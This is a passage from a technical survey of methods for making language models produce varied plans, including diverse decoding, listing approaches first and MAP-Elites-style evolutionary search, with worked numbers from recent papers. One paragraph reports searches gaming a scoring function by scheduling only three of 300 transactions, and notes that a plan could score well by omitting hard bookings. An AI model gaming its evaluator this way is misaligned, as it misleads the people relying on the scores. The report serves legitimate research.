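The same paper includes a task closer to planning, in which the model must turn a request with several valid readings into a database query. For instance, "employees with managers in the NYC office" could mean that the managers work in New York or that the employees do. None of the methods tested was much help in finding a second reading. With three queries per request, stochastic beam search covered 23.5% of the valid readings, plain sampling 23.3% and determinantal beam search 22.7%.

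Other evidence is mixed. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025), a study of how to estimate a model's uncertainty from ten answers, diverse beam search did consistently worse than ordinary beam search. But *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (Shi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) found that diverse beam search often beat plain sampling on the number of questions with at least one correct answer. That study used Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model, and several of its tests were multiple choice. On those tests, answers that pick different options will eventually include the right one, whether or not their reasoning differs.

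### Penalising similar meaning

Shi and colleagues designed a decoder that compares meaning instead of tokens. It also uses groups of beams. Because a single token gives little information about meaning, each beam tries several continuations of up to about ten tokens, stopping early at punctuation. At first, the decoder assigns each group a different direction in embedding space and favours continuations that move that way. Later, it favours continuations that are far from the other groups' texts. It discards any continuation whose probability is too far below the greedy answer's.

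With 25 answers per question, this raised coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct answer, by 1.4% to 5.2%, depending on the test. Without the later step that pushes groups apart, average coverage fell from 74.2% to 71.5%.

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling*, avoid beams altogether, remarking that beam search inherently lacks diversity in free-form text. While the language model writes a batch of answers, a small second network learns to predict the state of the model's last layer from the state of its first. The prediction is accurate when the text resembles what the batch already contains, and poor when it is new. If z is a token's ordinary logit and ẑ is the logit implied by the prediction, the decoder samples using

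$$z+\beta(z-\hat z).$$

Tokens that the small network did not predict become more likely. All the answers train the same network, so an idea in one answer becomes less likely to appear in the others. The extra computation slowed generation by less than 5%.

With GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, eight attempts per problem did about as well on some tests as 64 attempts with other methods. The gains were smaller elsewhere. On the 2025 AIME competition, 16 attempts with Qwen2.5-7B solved 31.7% of problems, compared with 30.3% for plain sampling, a difference of less than half a problem out of 30. In story writing, the average similarity between answers fell only from 0.58 to 0.57. Changing the setting β from 0.25 to 0.5 lowered the AIME score with 64 attempts from 46.7% to 30.0%.

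Penalising repeated meaning can reduce variety. Kong and colleagues tried it in their long conversations between copies of a model, using one set of embeddings for the penalty and a different set to measure the result. The penalty lowered average diversity from 0.144 to 0.110 within a conversation and from 0.214 to 0.108 between conversations.

All these methods depend on embeddings that reflect the differences that matter. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* reports a test of this in which researchers changed the final answer in some mathematics solutions and made harmless edits to others, such as replacing "So" with "Therefore". The changed answer moved the embedding further than the harmless edit in only 5% of comparisons. Telling the embedding model to ignore wording raised this to 15%. When the change was a swapped arithmetic operation, such as a plus for a minus, the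 same instruction raised the figure from 35% to 84%. An engineer could run a similar check on plans before relying on an embedding to separate them.

The main method in that paper samples a large pool of answers, then selects a small set that are both probable and far apart in embedding space. On school mathematics, the share of selected pairs with different final answers rose from 12% to 31%, but the share that reached the same answer in different ways stayed at about 10%. A model judge sorted those pairs, and it may have missed some differences in method. On harder competition problems, selection raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer in ten from 73.5% to 77.7%. But selection can only choose from answers already in the pool, and in the database task, pools of 200 queries contained at most 42% of the valid readings.

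In the clinic example, penalising similar meaning could steer the decoder away from an overnight switch with a booking check, because that plan reads much like plan A. The decoder could instead propose moving records one doctor at a time, which fails on the same incomplete file.

### Using these decoders for plans

Diverse beam search has to read and change the scores of all tokens at every step, for all groups at once. This is practical with an open model on one's own computer, but not with a service that returns only finished text. For the Gemma tests, the researchers loaded diverse beam search as a separate community module for Hugging Face's Transformers software library. They used ten beams, ten groups and a diversity penalty of 1, with random sampling turned off.

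Ten groups require about as much computation as writing ten plans. The groups must also run in order, because each one needs the choices of the groups before it. Meister and colleagues call this a large bottleneck when every group has one beam. The decoder by Shi and colleagues needs about three times the computation of ordinary grouped beams, but in practice it took only 25% to 35% longer.

Long outputs cause a more basic problem. A model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before its plan, and the groups' texts soon fall out of alignment, so the Hamming penalty compares unrelated words. The penalty also pushes groups to vary their stock openings. Shi and colleagues found that models are unusually confident about their first few tokens, which often form phrases such as "To solve this problem". Eight groups could therefore write eight different introductions and then propose the same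 plan.

*Avoidance Decoding for Diverse Multi-Branch Story Generation* (2025) addresses the timing problem with a decoder that compares each candidate token with all the tokens of earlier stories, so a repeated idea counts as overlap wherever it appears. The comparison grows with each story added, and the same method could compare a new plan with finished ones.

A simpler option is to vary only the first token of the model's reasoning. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that varying this token among the model's eight most likely options generally solved more problems than sampling at T = 1.3 or 1.6. The advantage was clearest with 8 to 32 attempts, and at 64 the higher temperatures sometimes did as well. The rest of each answer needs no overlap penalty, so the text stays coherent.

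The clinic's manager could apply this to plans by starting every answer with "The main idea is to", so that the next word is more likely to commit to an approach. The model would then continue from each of the eight most likely next words. Three of the eight could still be near-synonyms, such as "move", "transfer" and "migrate".

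## Listing approaches first and writing one plan for each

One way to get plans that take different approaches is to have the model name several approaches, then write one plan for each in a separate request. This is more direct than varying a plan's first word, since several first words can lead to the same idea. The model stays the same, so comparing this method with plain repeated sampling shows how many usable ideas repeated sampling misses.

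A list helps because each new item depends on the items before it. Suppose again that 85% of the clinic's plans follow approach A, 12% follow B and 3% follow C. Three independent samples have a 9% chance of including C. But if these are the only approaches and the model lists three without repeating itself, the list must include C. In practice, the list could still miss C, because the third item could be a variant of an earlier one, such as moving by doctor instead of by department.

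### Four ways to settle the approach first

PlanSearch builds ideas from smaller pieces. Wang and colleagues, who found that programs written from the same solution sketch tend to succeed or fail together, introduced it in the same 2024 paper. It works like this:

1. The model reads a programming problem and writes three to six observations about it.
2. A program forms every combination of up to two observations, including the empty one. Four observations give 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 combinations.
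3. The model derives new observations from each combination, and the program combines these in the same way.
4. For each final combination, the model describes a solution in words. It then assumes that this solution is wrong, criticises it, and describes another.
5. The model turns each description into an outline of a program, and then into Python code.

With four observations at both levels, this makes 11 × 11 × 2 = 242 programs. Wang and colleagues usually got 300 to 400. Many of the observations may be false, but they only need to lead the model to a wider range of ideas. In the clinic's case, the model might note that the old system's licence lasts another month and that both systems can print a list of appointments. Combining these observations suggests plan C. The model could also reach plan C by criticising plan A, if it notes that the exported file might be incomplete.

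*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) needs only one request for the whole list. The request asks the model for several answers, such as five, with a probability for each. In the paper's illustration, five separate requests for a joke about coffee return the same joke five times, while one request for five jokes with probabilities returns five different ones. To get less typical answers, the user can ask only for those with a probability below some threshold, such as 0.1. The model writes these probabilities as part of its text. They aren't the probabilities the program uses for sampling, so a 3% beside plan C doesn't mean the model would choose it in 3% of samples.

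*Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2026) introduced a more structured method called GROOT. The model draws up a tree of the decisions needed to solve a problem and picks several different paths from the root to a leaf, each of which becomes an approach. For the clinic, the first decision might be whether to switch at once, in stages, or after running both systems together, and the next might be how to check the data. Any two paths differ in at least one decision, whereas two items in an ordinary list may be rewordings of each other. But the model also chooses the decisions, so two paths might differ only in a minor one, such as who emails the staff.

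GROOT then gives the model each approach in a separate request, as a hidden instruction. The model writes a full answer as if it had thought of the approach itself. Gurung and colleagues hide the approach because they use the answers to train models. They also tested a two-stage form of Verbalized Sampling, in which the model first lists short approaches with probabilities and then writes a full answer for each.

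*Intent Factored Generation* (2025) describes a method of the same name, in which the model first writes a short statement of intent, such as a few keywords, at a higher temperature, and then writes the answer at a lower one. Raising the temperature for a thousand-token plan mostly changes its wording, but changing one word in a five-word intent is likely to change the idea. However, the model writes each intent without seeing the others, rather than in one list, so twenty intents could all be "overnight switch".

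### PlanSearch on programming problems

Wang and colleagues first checked whether models were missing the right idea or failing to turn it into code. They had GPT-4o make 1,000 attempts at each problem, kept the problems it solved, and had a model describe a working program for each in a few words. They then gave the description to GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model. Even a ten-token description clearly raised its score, so GPT-4o-mini could carry out some ideas that it rarely found on its own.

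They then tested PlanSearch, plain sampling and a simpler method called IdeaSearch on LiveCodeBench. In IdeaSearch, the model describes a solution in words and a separate request turns the description into code. The table shows the share of problems each method solved.

| Model | One plain attempt | 200 plain attempts | 200 with IdeaSearch | 200 with PlanSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0% | 53.3% | 59.4% | 64.9% |
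| GPT-4o | 41.3% | 60.6% | 70.4% | 73.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3% | 55.6% | 70.2% | 77.0% |
| o1-mini | 69.5% | 90.8% | 91.2% | 91.3% |

PlanSearch raised Claude's score with 200 attempts from 55.6% to 77.0%. IdeaSearch, which samples each idea separately and doesn't combine observations, achieved two thirds of that gain. For Claude, describing the idea before writing code therefore mattered more than PlanSearch's more elaborate search.

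These results are now mainly of historical interest, because today's leading models usually reason at length before answering and the first three models did not. The only reasoning model tested, o1-mini, gained half a point. It had little room to improve, so we can't tell from this result whether listing approaches would help a reasoning model on problems it usually fails.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether more diverse ideas go with a larger benefit from repeated attempts. For each problem, they used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each pair in a sample of up to 40 programs had similar ideas. The diversity score is the share of pairs judged to have different ideas. Across models and methods, a higher score went with a larger relative improvement from one attempt to 200.

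This supports the view that PlanSearch works by varying the ideas, but the comparison is somewhat biased toward that conclusion. For several models, PlanSearch lowered the success rate of single attempts, which also makes the relative improvement larger because it is measured from a lower base.

### Problems on which the usual answer fails

Gurung and colleagues chose problems on which plain sampling rarely works. They had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, make 64 attempts at each programming problem from the Cobalt collection, and kept the 1,833 training problems it solved at most twice. They then gave each method four attempts per problem.

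| Method | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| Plain sampling, T = 0.85 | 42 |
| Plain sampling, T = 1.5 | 60 |
| GROOT | 155 |

They estimate that plain sampling would need about 26 attempts per problem to match the 155 problems GROOT solved with four. At T = 1.5, 64 plain attempts solved 379 problems, and 64 × 155/379 is about 26 if the number of solved problems grows in proportion to the number of attempts. At that rate, four plain attempts would have solved 24 problems, but they solved 60. The number solved evidently grows faster at first, and a power-law curve through both plain-sampling results reaches 155 after about 17 attempts. GROOT also needs an extra request to produce the approaches, so its four attempts use about as much compute as five plain ones, but they solve as many problems as roughly 17.

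GROOT's individual attempts also succeeded more often. Its 7,332 attempts produced 220 correct programs, compared with 44 for plain sampling, though more than 90% of the problems stayed unsolved. The choice of problems helps explain the difference, because almost any other approach has a better chance when the model's usual one nearly always fails. The result is therefore a poor guide to how GROOT would do on ordinary problems, but it is relevant to backup plans because it shows that a model can sometimes supply an approach that works where its usual one doesn't.

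The tree may not be essential. Gurung and colleagues repeated the test with another small model, Nemotron3-Nano-4B, on problems that were hard for it. Given four attempts, the model solved 52 problems with plain sampling, 115 with GROOT and 137 with a list of approaches and probabilities.

They also tested story planning, which is closer to the clinic's task because no program can mark a plan right or wrong. Qwen3-4B planned a book's next passage, which was about 200 words long. They then measured how much the plan reduced the real passage's perplexity, meaning how hard the text is for the model to predict. Each method produced 16 plans for each of 6,295 passages.

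GROOT found at least one plan that lowered perplexity by 15% or more for 286 passages, compared with 156 for plain sampling. Both numbers are small, at 4.5% and 2.5% of the passages. With a less demanding threshold of 5%, temperature made a much larger difference:

| Method | Passages with a plan above 5%, T = 0.85 | Same, T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1,921 | 5,326 |
| GROOT | 2,775 | 5,366 |
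| List with probabilities | 2,835 | 5,310 |

Listing approaches added almost nothing at the higher temperature. This may be because a plan can pass the lower threshold just by mentioning a few details from the real passage, and random variation may be enough to produce those. The measure also scores a plan by how well it matches what the book's author wrote, so a good plan for a different continuation would score badly.

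### Combining a list with a higher temperature

In programming, choosing approaches first and raising the temperature work better together than either does alone. GROOT has one stage for choosing approaches and another for writing solutions, and each can have its own temperature. Gurung and colleagues tried many combinations of the two temperatures on the 1,833 hard problems. Raising the temperature for choosing approaches from 0.1 to 2 increased the average number of solved problems from 146 to 169 with GROOT, and from 143 to 162 with a list and probabilities. Raising the temperature for writing solutions helped only up to T = 1, and at T = 2 the average fell to 141 with both methods. Every combination beat plain sampling, whose best average was 64 problems, at T = 1.5.

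Combining a higher temperature with listing also worked better than either alone when the researchers trained copies of Qwen3-4B on the story plans. They gave each copy 16 attempts per passage and measured the share of passages for which at least one plan lowered perplexity by 10% or more. Copies trained on plain samples reached 7.9%, or 10.1% when the samples were drawn at T = 1.5. Copies trained on GROOT's plans reached 12.4%, or 14.0% at T = 1.5.

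*Intent Factored Generation* reports a smaller effect. It tested Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, an open model for programming, on 182 recent LiveCodeBench problems. The intents were comments in the code, one for every one to three lines, so they varied the individual steps more than the overall approach. With ten attempts per problem, the method solved 55 problems, compared with 48 for ordinary generation. With one attempt, it solved 30, compared with 34. Both differences are small enough that chance may explain much of them.

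The best temperatures were close, at 0.73 for the comments and 0.60 for the code. Using one temperature for both still improved on ordinary generation, but by less than using two. On mathematics problems, one temperature worked as well as two, so the benefit there came from stating each step before writing it, not from the extra randomness.

The method did better on short texts. The researchers trained a model to write readers' comments on news articles, using a few keywords as the intent. At high levels of variety, its comments were more coherent than those from ordinary sampling. Diverse beam search also produced coherent comments, but they all had much the same meaning.

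The programming results suggest that the clinic's manager should sample the list of approaches at a temperature somewhat above 1 and write the plans at the usual setting. Garbled text is easy to spot and delete in a list of one-sentence approaches but may go unnoticed in a long plan.

### Whether the probabilities matter

Zhang and colleagues explain the value of stated probabilities with a theory of why post-training makes answers repetitive. Their explanation is that people who compare answers tend to prefer familiar text, even when a less familiar answer is just as good. Suppose that people reward an answer for its true quality, r, plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model. Training on those preferences then leads to

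$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model's probability for answer y to prompt x, $\pi^*$ is the probability after training, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model. Among equally good answers, training raises each probability to the power γ and rescales the results. This is the formula for a lower temperature, applied to whole answers instead of tokens.

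Suppose a base model uses three equally good approaches 60%, 25% and 15% of the time. If α and β are equal, γ is 2 and the shares become 81%, 14% and 5%. A slight preference for familiar text can therefore make a common approach dominant even if nobody thinks it is better.

To check that people have this preference, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. Raters tended to give higher helpfulness ratings to the answer that was more typical for a base model, and the estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65 with two base models. This confirms the bias in one set of ratings but doesn't show how much of the lost variety it explains. In the reasoning model that Karouzos and colleagues studied, most of the loss came from instruction tuning, which uses no preference ratings.

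According to the theory, a model asked for one joke returns the most typical joke, while a model asked for several jokes with probabilities returns the most typical distribution of jokes, which should resemble what it learned in pretraining. A request for a plain list should fall between the two. Zhang and colleagues tested this on poems, stories and jokes, measuring variety with embeddings and human raters. The table gives the average distance between embeddings as a percentage, then the human rating of variety from 1 to 4.

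| Task | One answer per request | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 / 1.90 | 18.3 / 2.07 | 21.9 / 2.39 |
| Stories | 22.2 / 2.74 | 29.6 / 2.76 | 34.7 / 3.06 |
| Jokes | 30.0 / 1.83 | 58.8 / 2.93 | 62.5 / 3.01 |

For jokes, the plain list provided almost all of the gain in both embedding distance and human ratings. For stories, it provided more than half of the gain in embedding distance, but the raters noticed almost no difference until the request included probabilities. The human ratings are better evidence that the probabilities help, because embeddings are unreliable for counting ideas, though the ratings cover only ten topics per task.

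Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, found no such advantage. They asked models to list every answer they could to open-ended requests such as "Tell me a funny joke." Their score adds up the quality of all the distinct answers and divides the total by the highest score possible for that number of answers. With 200 answers per request, the results were:

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 8B |
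|---|---|---|
| List all possible answers | 24.8% | 26.1% |
| The same, with probabilities | 19.6% | 23.8% |
| The original Verbalized Sampling prompt | 17.5% | 25.5% |

The two studies differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues asked for five answers at a time and measured how different the answers were, while Liu and colleagues asked for as many as possible and also scored quality. Neither study tested plans. Both support asking for a list, so the manager can ask for one and treat the probabilities as optional.

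Listing approaches first also produces more varied plans than asking the model to be unusual. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their prompts to ask for unusual ideas, the number of ideas barely increased.

### Why the average plan may get worse

Asking for a long list gives more distinct answers but lowers their quality. Liu and colleagues collected 50 answers to each of 1,000 real user requests from 18 open models. On average, asking for one answer at a time gave 13.7 distinct answers, and asking for a list gave 27.8. The average quality score was 4.9 for single answers and 3.7 for answers in lists, and later answers in a list tended to be worse. On a second set of requests, answers in lists were about a third as long as single answers.

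This is a good reason to separate the list from the plans. The manager could ask for eight one-sentence approaches, delete the duplicates, and request a full plan for each remaining approach in a new conversation. The last plan then gets as much space as the first, and the total is at most nine requests instead of eight. Zhang and colleagues also recommend short lists, repeated if necessary, because quality drops when a model produces too many answers at once.

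Even with separate requests, a plan based on a randomly chosen approach may be less likely to work than the model's usual plan. PlanSearch lowered the success rate of single attempts for several models, most clearly for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on LiveCodeBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that spreading attempts over more ideas makes each idea, including the right one, less likely to come up.

Suppose that a model knows four approaches to a problem, that exactly one works, and that the model always carries it out correctly. Choosing at random from a list of all four gives a 25% chance of success in one attempt, and trying all four is certain to succeed. The comparison with plain sampling depends on which approach works:

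| Approach that works | One plain sample | One from the list | Four plain samples | All four from the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The favourite, with an 85% share | 85% | 25% | 99.9% | 100% |
| A rare one, with a 3% share | 3% | 25% | 11% | 100% |

When the model's usual approach works, listing approaches first makes a single attempt much worse and adds almost nothing over several attempts. Listing improves results in both cases when only a rare approach works. This may be why it made single attempts worse on the full range of LiveCodeBench problems but better on problems that Gurung and colleagues had selected because plain sampling failed.

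A larger set of ideas is therefore most useful to someone who can tell which ones work. Programming problems usually come with a few sample tests. When Wang and colleagues discarded the programs that failed these tests, PlanSearch with Claude solved 77.1% of problems in 20 submissions, about as many as it solved in 200 submissions without the filter. *Intent Factored Generation* warns that the method helps with reasoning only if there is a reliable way to check answers. The clinic has no such tests, so the manager should keep the model's ordinary plan in the set and compare the listed plans with it rather than pick one at random.

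### What a model leaves off its list

A list can only include approaches that the model produces, and a longer search doesn't always find the rest. Gurung and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-4B on correct answers from their four-attempt experiments to see whether the variety would carry over to ordinary sampling. On hard problems from two other collections, the share solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 5.2% to 15.5% with GROOT's answers and to 17.5% with answers from a list with probabilities. Training on plain samples left it at 5.2%. Training only on incorrect answers from the two methods still raised it to 12.8% and 14.8%, so a range of approaches helped even when the answers were wrong.

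But on the problems that the OJBench collection labels as hard, the share barely moved, from 2.0% to 2.4%. Training with eight approaches per problem instead of four didn't help either. Gurung and colleagues suggest that the model may soon run out of reasonable approaches it can both find and carry out.

A model that can't find an approach needs different help from one that can't carry it out. GPT-4o-mini did much better when it received a short description of a working solution, so for some problems it needed only the idea, which a person or another model could supply. Liu and colleagues found that no single model gave the best set of answers to every request, but splitting the 50 answers between the two best models raised the average score only from 23.8% to 25.6%.

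Lee and colleagues found that adding an approach to the list helps little if the model can't carry it out. In a clinic, the staff must also be able to follow the plan.

The request can also keep the model from listing an approach. If the manager asks how to load the exported file into the new system, the model will probably assume the file is complete, and every path through a GROOT tree may then depend on that assumption.

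## Running a novelty or quality-diversity search with a language model

An evolutionary search builds on earlier plans over many requests, whereas asking the model for a list of approaches takes one request and never builds on the results. In the search, a program stores the plans found so far, repeatedly asks the model to change one of them, and applies a rule for keeping or discarding each result. That rule largely determines whether the search ends with one polished plan or a varied set.

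### Novelty search

A search that keeps only the best plan so far fails on deceptive problems, where the way to the best solution leads through solutions that score worse. For example, suppose robots in a maze score higher the closer they get to the exit. If a dead end runs close to the exit, robots that drive into it score well. The correct route leads away from the exit at first, so the search discards the robots that take it.

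Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed ignoring the goal. Their method, novelty search, scores a solution x by how much its behaviour differs from the behaviour of its nearest neighbours:

$$\text{novelty}(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}\big(b(x),b(y_i)\big).$$

Here b(x) describes what the solution x does, such as where the robot ends up, and $y_1,\dots,y_k$ are the k solutions found so far whose behaviour is most similar to that of x. Once many robots have ended up in the dead end, another one there scores close to zero, and a robot that stops anywhere new scores higher. The search therefore spreads through the maze and can reach the exit even though the score doesn't measure distance to it.

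Suppose the clinic describes each plan by the number of days the old system stays on after the new one opens. The archive, the set of solutions the search keeps, holds plans with 0, 0, 1, 2 and 14 days, and k is 3. Another overnight switch, with 0 days, has a novelty of 0.33. Plan C, with 30 days, is 16, 28 and 29 days from its three nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 24. But novelty alone also gives high scores to pointless extremes, such as 294 for a plan that runs both systems for 300 days.

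Quality-diversity search therefore also measures how good each solution is. It keeps the best solution found of each kind, rather than only the best one overall.

### MAP-Elites on a grid of clinic plans

The standard quality-diversity method is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. The user first chooses a descriptor, meaning the features that determine what kind of solution something is. The possible values form a grid, and each cell holds at most one solution. Röpke, Coward and colleagues (2026), in *DÉJÀQ*, describe the procedure, which starts with a few solutions in their cells and then repeats four steps:

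1. Selection: pick a solution from the archive as the parent.
2. Variation: change it to make a new solution.
3. Evaluation: score the new solution and use the descriptor to find its cell.
4. Replacement: put the new solution in the cell if the cell is empty or the current occupant scores lower. Otherwise, discard it.

Suppose the clinic's descriptor has two features: how the clinic switches (overnight, in stages, or with both systems side by side) and who does the work (clinic staff, the software supplier or a contractor). The scores below are made up and stand for a judge's rating out of 100.

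| Step | Parent | Change | Cell of the new plan | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | the model's usual plan | overnight, staff | 70 | fills the cell |
| 1 | overnight, staff | move one department at a time | stages, staff | 62 | fills an empty cell |
| 2 | overnight, staff | rewrite as a checklist | overnight, staff | 68 | discarded |
| 3 | stages, staff | have the supplier load the data | stages, supplier | 66 | fills an empty cell |
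| 4 | stages, supplier | keep the old system running meanwhile | side by side, supplier | 55 | fills an empty cell |
| 5 | side by side, supplier | have staff enter every change in both systems | side by side, staff | 58 | fills an empty cell |
| 6 | stages, staff | start with the smallest department | stages, staff | 71 | replaces the 62 |

After six steps, the grid looks like this:

| | Staff | Supplier | Contractor |
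|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight | 70 | empty | empty |
| In stages | 71 | 66 | empty |
| Side by side | 58 | 55 | empty |

Step 5 produced plan C, which scores well below the overnight switch but keeps its place because it competes only with other side-by-side plans that staff carry out. A search that kept only the best plan would have discarded the first staged plan at step 1, leaving no parent for step 3 or for step 6, which produced the highest score.

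Researchers usually report two numbers for such a grid. Coverage is the share of cells filled, here 5 out of 9. The QD-score is the sum of the scores in the filled cells, here 320. *GAE* (2026) notes that the QD-score can't fall during a search, because only a better solution can replace the one in a cell.

Mouret and Clune's method usually picks parents at random, regardless of score. Calamita, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *From Admission to Retention*, tested favouring high-scoring parents on a simulated robot, using a method related to novelty search and no language model. A slight preference made no difference, but a strong one cut coverage from nearly 100% to 52% and left the best score about the same.

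Keeping intermediate plans also lets a search reach a plan that the model almost never writes in one go. Suppose plan C is three changes away from the usual overnight switch, and the model makes those changes with probabilities of 20%, 10% and 10%. A single sample makes all three with a probability of 0.2%, so reaching plan C takes 500 samples on average. A search that keeps each intermediate plan and always picks the right parent needs an average of 5 + 10 + 10 = 25 requests. If it picks the right parent only a third of the time, it needs 75.

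### Letting the model write and judge the changes

*Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) describes variation in the classical method as adding random noise to the numbers that define a solution, with every direction equally likely. This can work for the angles of a robot's joints, but changing random letters in a clinic plan would only add typing errors.

A language model can make meaningful changes to a plan. *EvoMaestro* (2026) distinguishes mutation, in which the model reads one parent and proposes a specific edit, from crossover, in which it reads two or more and combines their ideas. Crossing a staged plan with plan C might give a plan in which each department runs both systems for a week.

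Donaghy and Rastogi (2026), in *DEI*, trace this use of language models to *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman and colleagues, 2022), which showed that a model trained on code could supply the mutations. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley and colleagues, 2023) then replaced hand-written scoring functions with language-model judges. The clinic needs both, because no program can measure how good a plan is or tell a staged move from an overnight one. A judge that wasn't used in the search should check the final plans, as with training on a judge's scores.

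The search can also ask the model for a plan in a particular cell. *ELITEREPLAY* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026) searched for different database queries that answer the same question. For each question, a second model named the approaches that might work. The search chose one that the archive lacked, showed the first model a correct query, preferably one that used a different approach, and asked for a query using the chosen approach. If the new query was correct, the second model classified it by the approach it actually used, which was sometimes not the requested one. The clinic's judge should likewise classify each plan by what it actually proposes, without seeing which cell it was meant for, because a model asked for a side-by-side plan may return an overnight switch with a new title.

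### How program searches keep their variety

Most of these systems evolve programs, since a computer can run and score them. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. The user supplies a starting program and a scoring function (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). Gemini models then read earlier programs with their scores and propose edits, and the system scores the results and adds promising ones to a database. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20%.

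AlphaEvolve uses techniques such as MAP-Elites or islands to stop the database from filling with near-copies, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). Islands are separate populations that evolve independently and occasionally exchange members. OpenEvolve, an open-source version, gives each island its own MAP-Elites grid.

ShinkaEvolve (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025), from Sakana AI, uses islands and two further safeguards. First, it favours programs with high scores and few offspring when choosing parents. A program that has produced four variants gets a fifth of the weight of one with the same score and no variants. Second, it uses a novelty filter. If a new program's embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.95 with that of any program on its island, a language model decides whether the difference is meaningful, and the system discards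 the program if it isn't.

Lange and colleagues tested both safeguards on the problem of packing 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Always using the best program as the parent worked well at first, but progress then stalled, while results kept improving under their rule for choosing parents. Removing the novelty filter made results much worse. The embeddings did most of the filtering, and the extra check by a language model added little.

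*Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar test on a system that invents input variables for prediction models. Merging the system's islands into one population hurt performance more than any other change tested, because the search settled on a few dominant patterns.

These tests are good evidence that variety helps a search find one excellent solution. They are weaker evidence that a manager would get a varied set of plans, because they measured performance, not the number of approaches left at the end. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) compared many combinations of such parts and found that none was best on every task.

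Newer systems keep the grid and give the model more control. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), each island has a MAP-Elites grid and an agent that receives descriptions of the best programs from neighbouring islands and can choose whether to use them. *SceneDesigner3D* (2026) is closer to planning because it evolves furniture layouts, using Claude Opus 5.5 to make the changes. Its cells record which quarter of the room each large object occupies, and a layout that is the first in its cell gets a bonus when the search picks parents. For one type of change, the model must ignore the existing positions and move at least 70% of the movable floor objects, so it can't make only a minor edit.

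*LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (2026) applies the method to automated planning, but its grid holds rules that guide a planning program, not the plans themselves.

### The best result for the same money

A search request uses more tokens than a plain sample because its prompt contains the parent solution and often several others. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured the difference in 600 runs of three search methods on five tasks, using GPT-5-mini. Each new program took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens with search, counting retries and other extra requests, and 4,000 to 6,000 with plain sampling. The average ratio was 5.7, so a comparison that gives each method the same number of programs gives search almost six times the computation.

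With the same number of tokens, evolution's best score was at most 5% higher than plain sampling's in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method, and in one of those 12 it was slightly lower. It was 23% to 28% higher in the other three, which all involved the Heilbronn problem. The goal of this problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible, and repeatedly editing a good answer keeps improving it.

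The advantage also depended on the model. On a data-transfer planning task, it was at most 5% with GPT-5-mini but 53% to 59% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the main comparison stopped, the evolutionary searches were still improving and plain sampling had nearly levelled off, so a larger budget would probably have favoured evolution more.

Searches were also good at finding faults in the scoring. On one task, programs had to schedule 300 transactions. One method's best program scored five times as high as the best from plain sampling, but it had scheduled only three transactions. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used this trick. Once Oved and colleagues required programs to include every transaction, the method's advantage fell to 2%. A clinic plan could similarly earn a high rating by leaving out the hardest bookings.

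In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) gave each method $20 for each of nine mathematical problems. Plain sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of them. A simple variant, which showed the model randomly selected earlier programs that had run successfully, did so on six. They could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so luck may have affected individual results. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026), however, these simple methods did worse than AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on the three domains tested. That paper proposes another simple method, which samples many edits to the best solution so far. This avoids the work of maintaining an archive, but it also gives up the set of alternatives that a manager would want.

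Changing how the problem was stated helped more than changing the search. On one problem, every method Gideoni and colleagues tested reached 0.3521, where lower is better. After they rewrote the problem to allow a wider class of functions, every method reached 0.3482. For the clinic, asking how to move the appointments safely instead of how to load the exported file might help more than a hundred rounds of evolutionary search.

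The extra cost of each request can cancel the benefit of intermediate steps. In the earlier example, a search that picked the right parent a third of the time needed 75 requests to reach plan C. If each request costs 5.7 times as much as a plain sample, the search costs as much as about 430 plain samples, close to the 500 that plain sampling needs. The ratio would probably be lower for clinic plans, because a plan and one parent are shorter than a program and part of an archive, but every new plan also needs a request to the judge.

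### The cost of each filled cell

The best score doesn't measure variety, so a comparison by Moussa and colleagues is more relevant to someone who wants a varied set. They ran MAP-Elites on 1,000 database questions with Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. For each question, the model first wrote eight ordinary samples, then eight rounds of eight variations. Only correct queries could fill a cell. The last column below shows the number of new attempts per newly filled cell at each stage, calculated from their totals.

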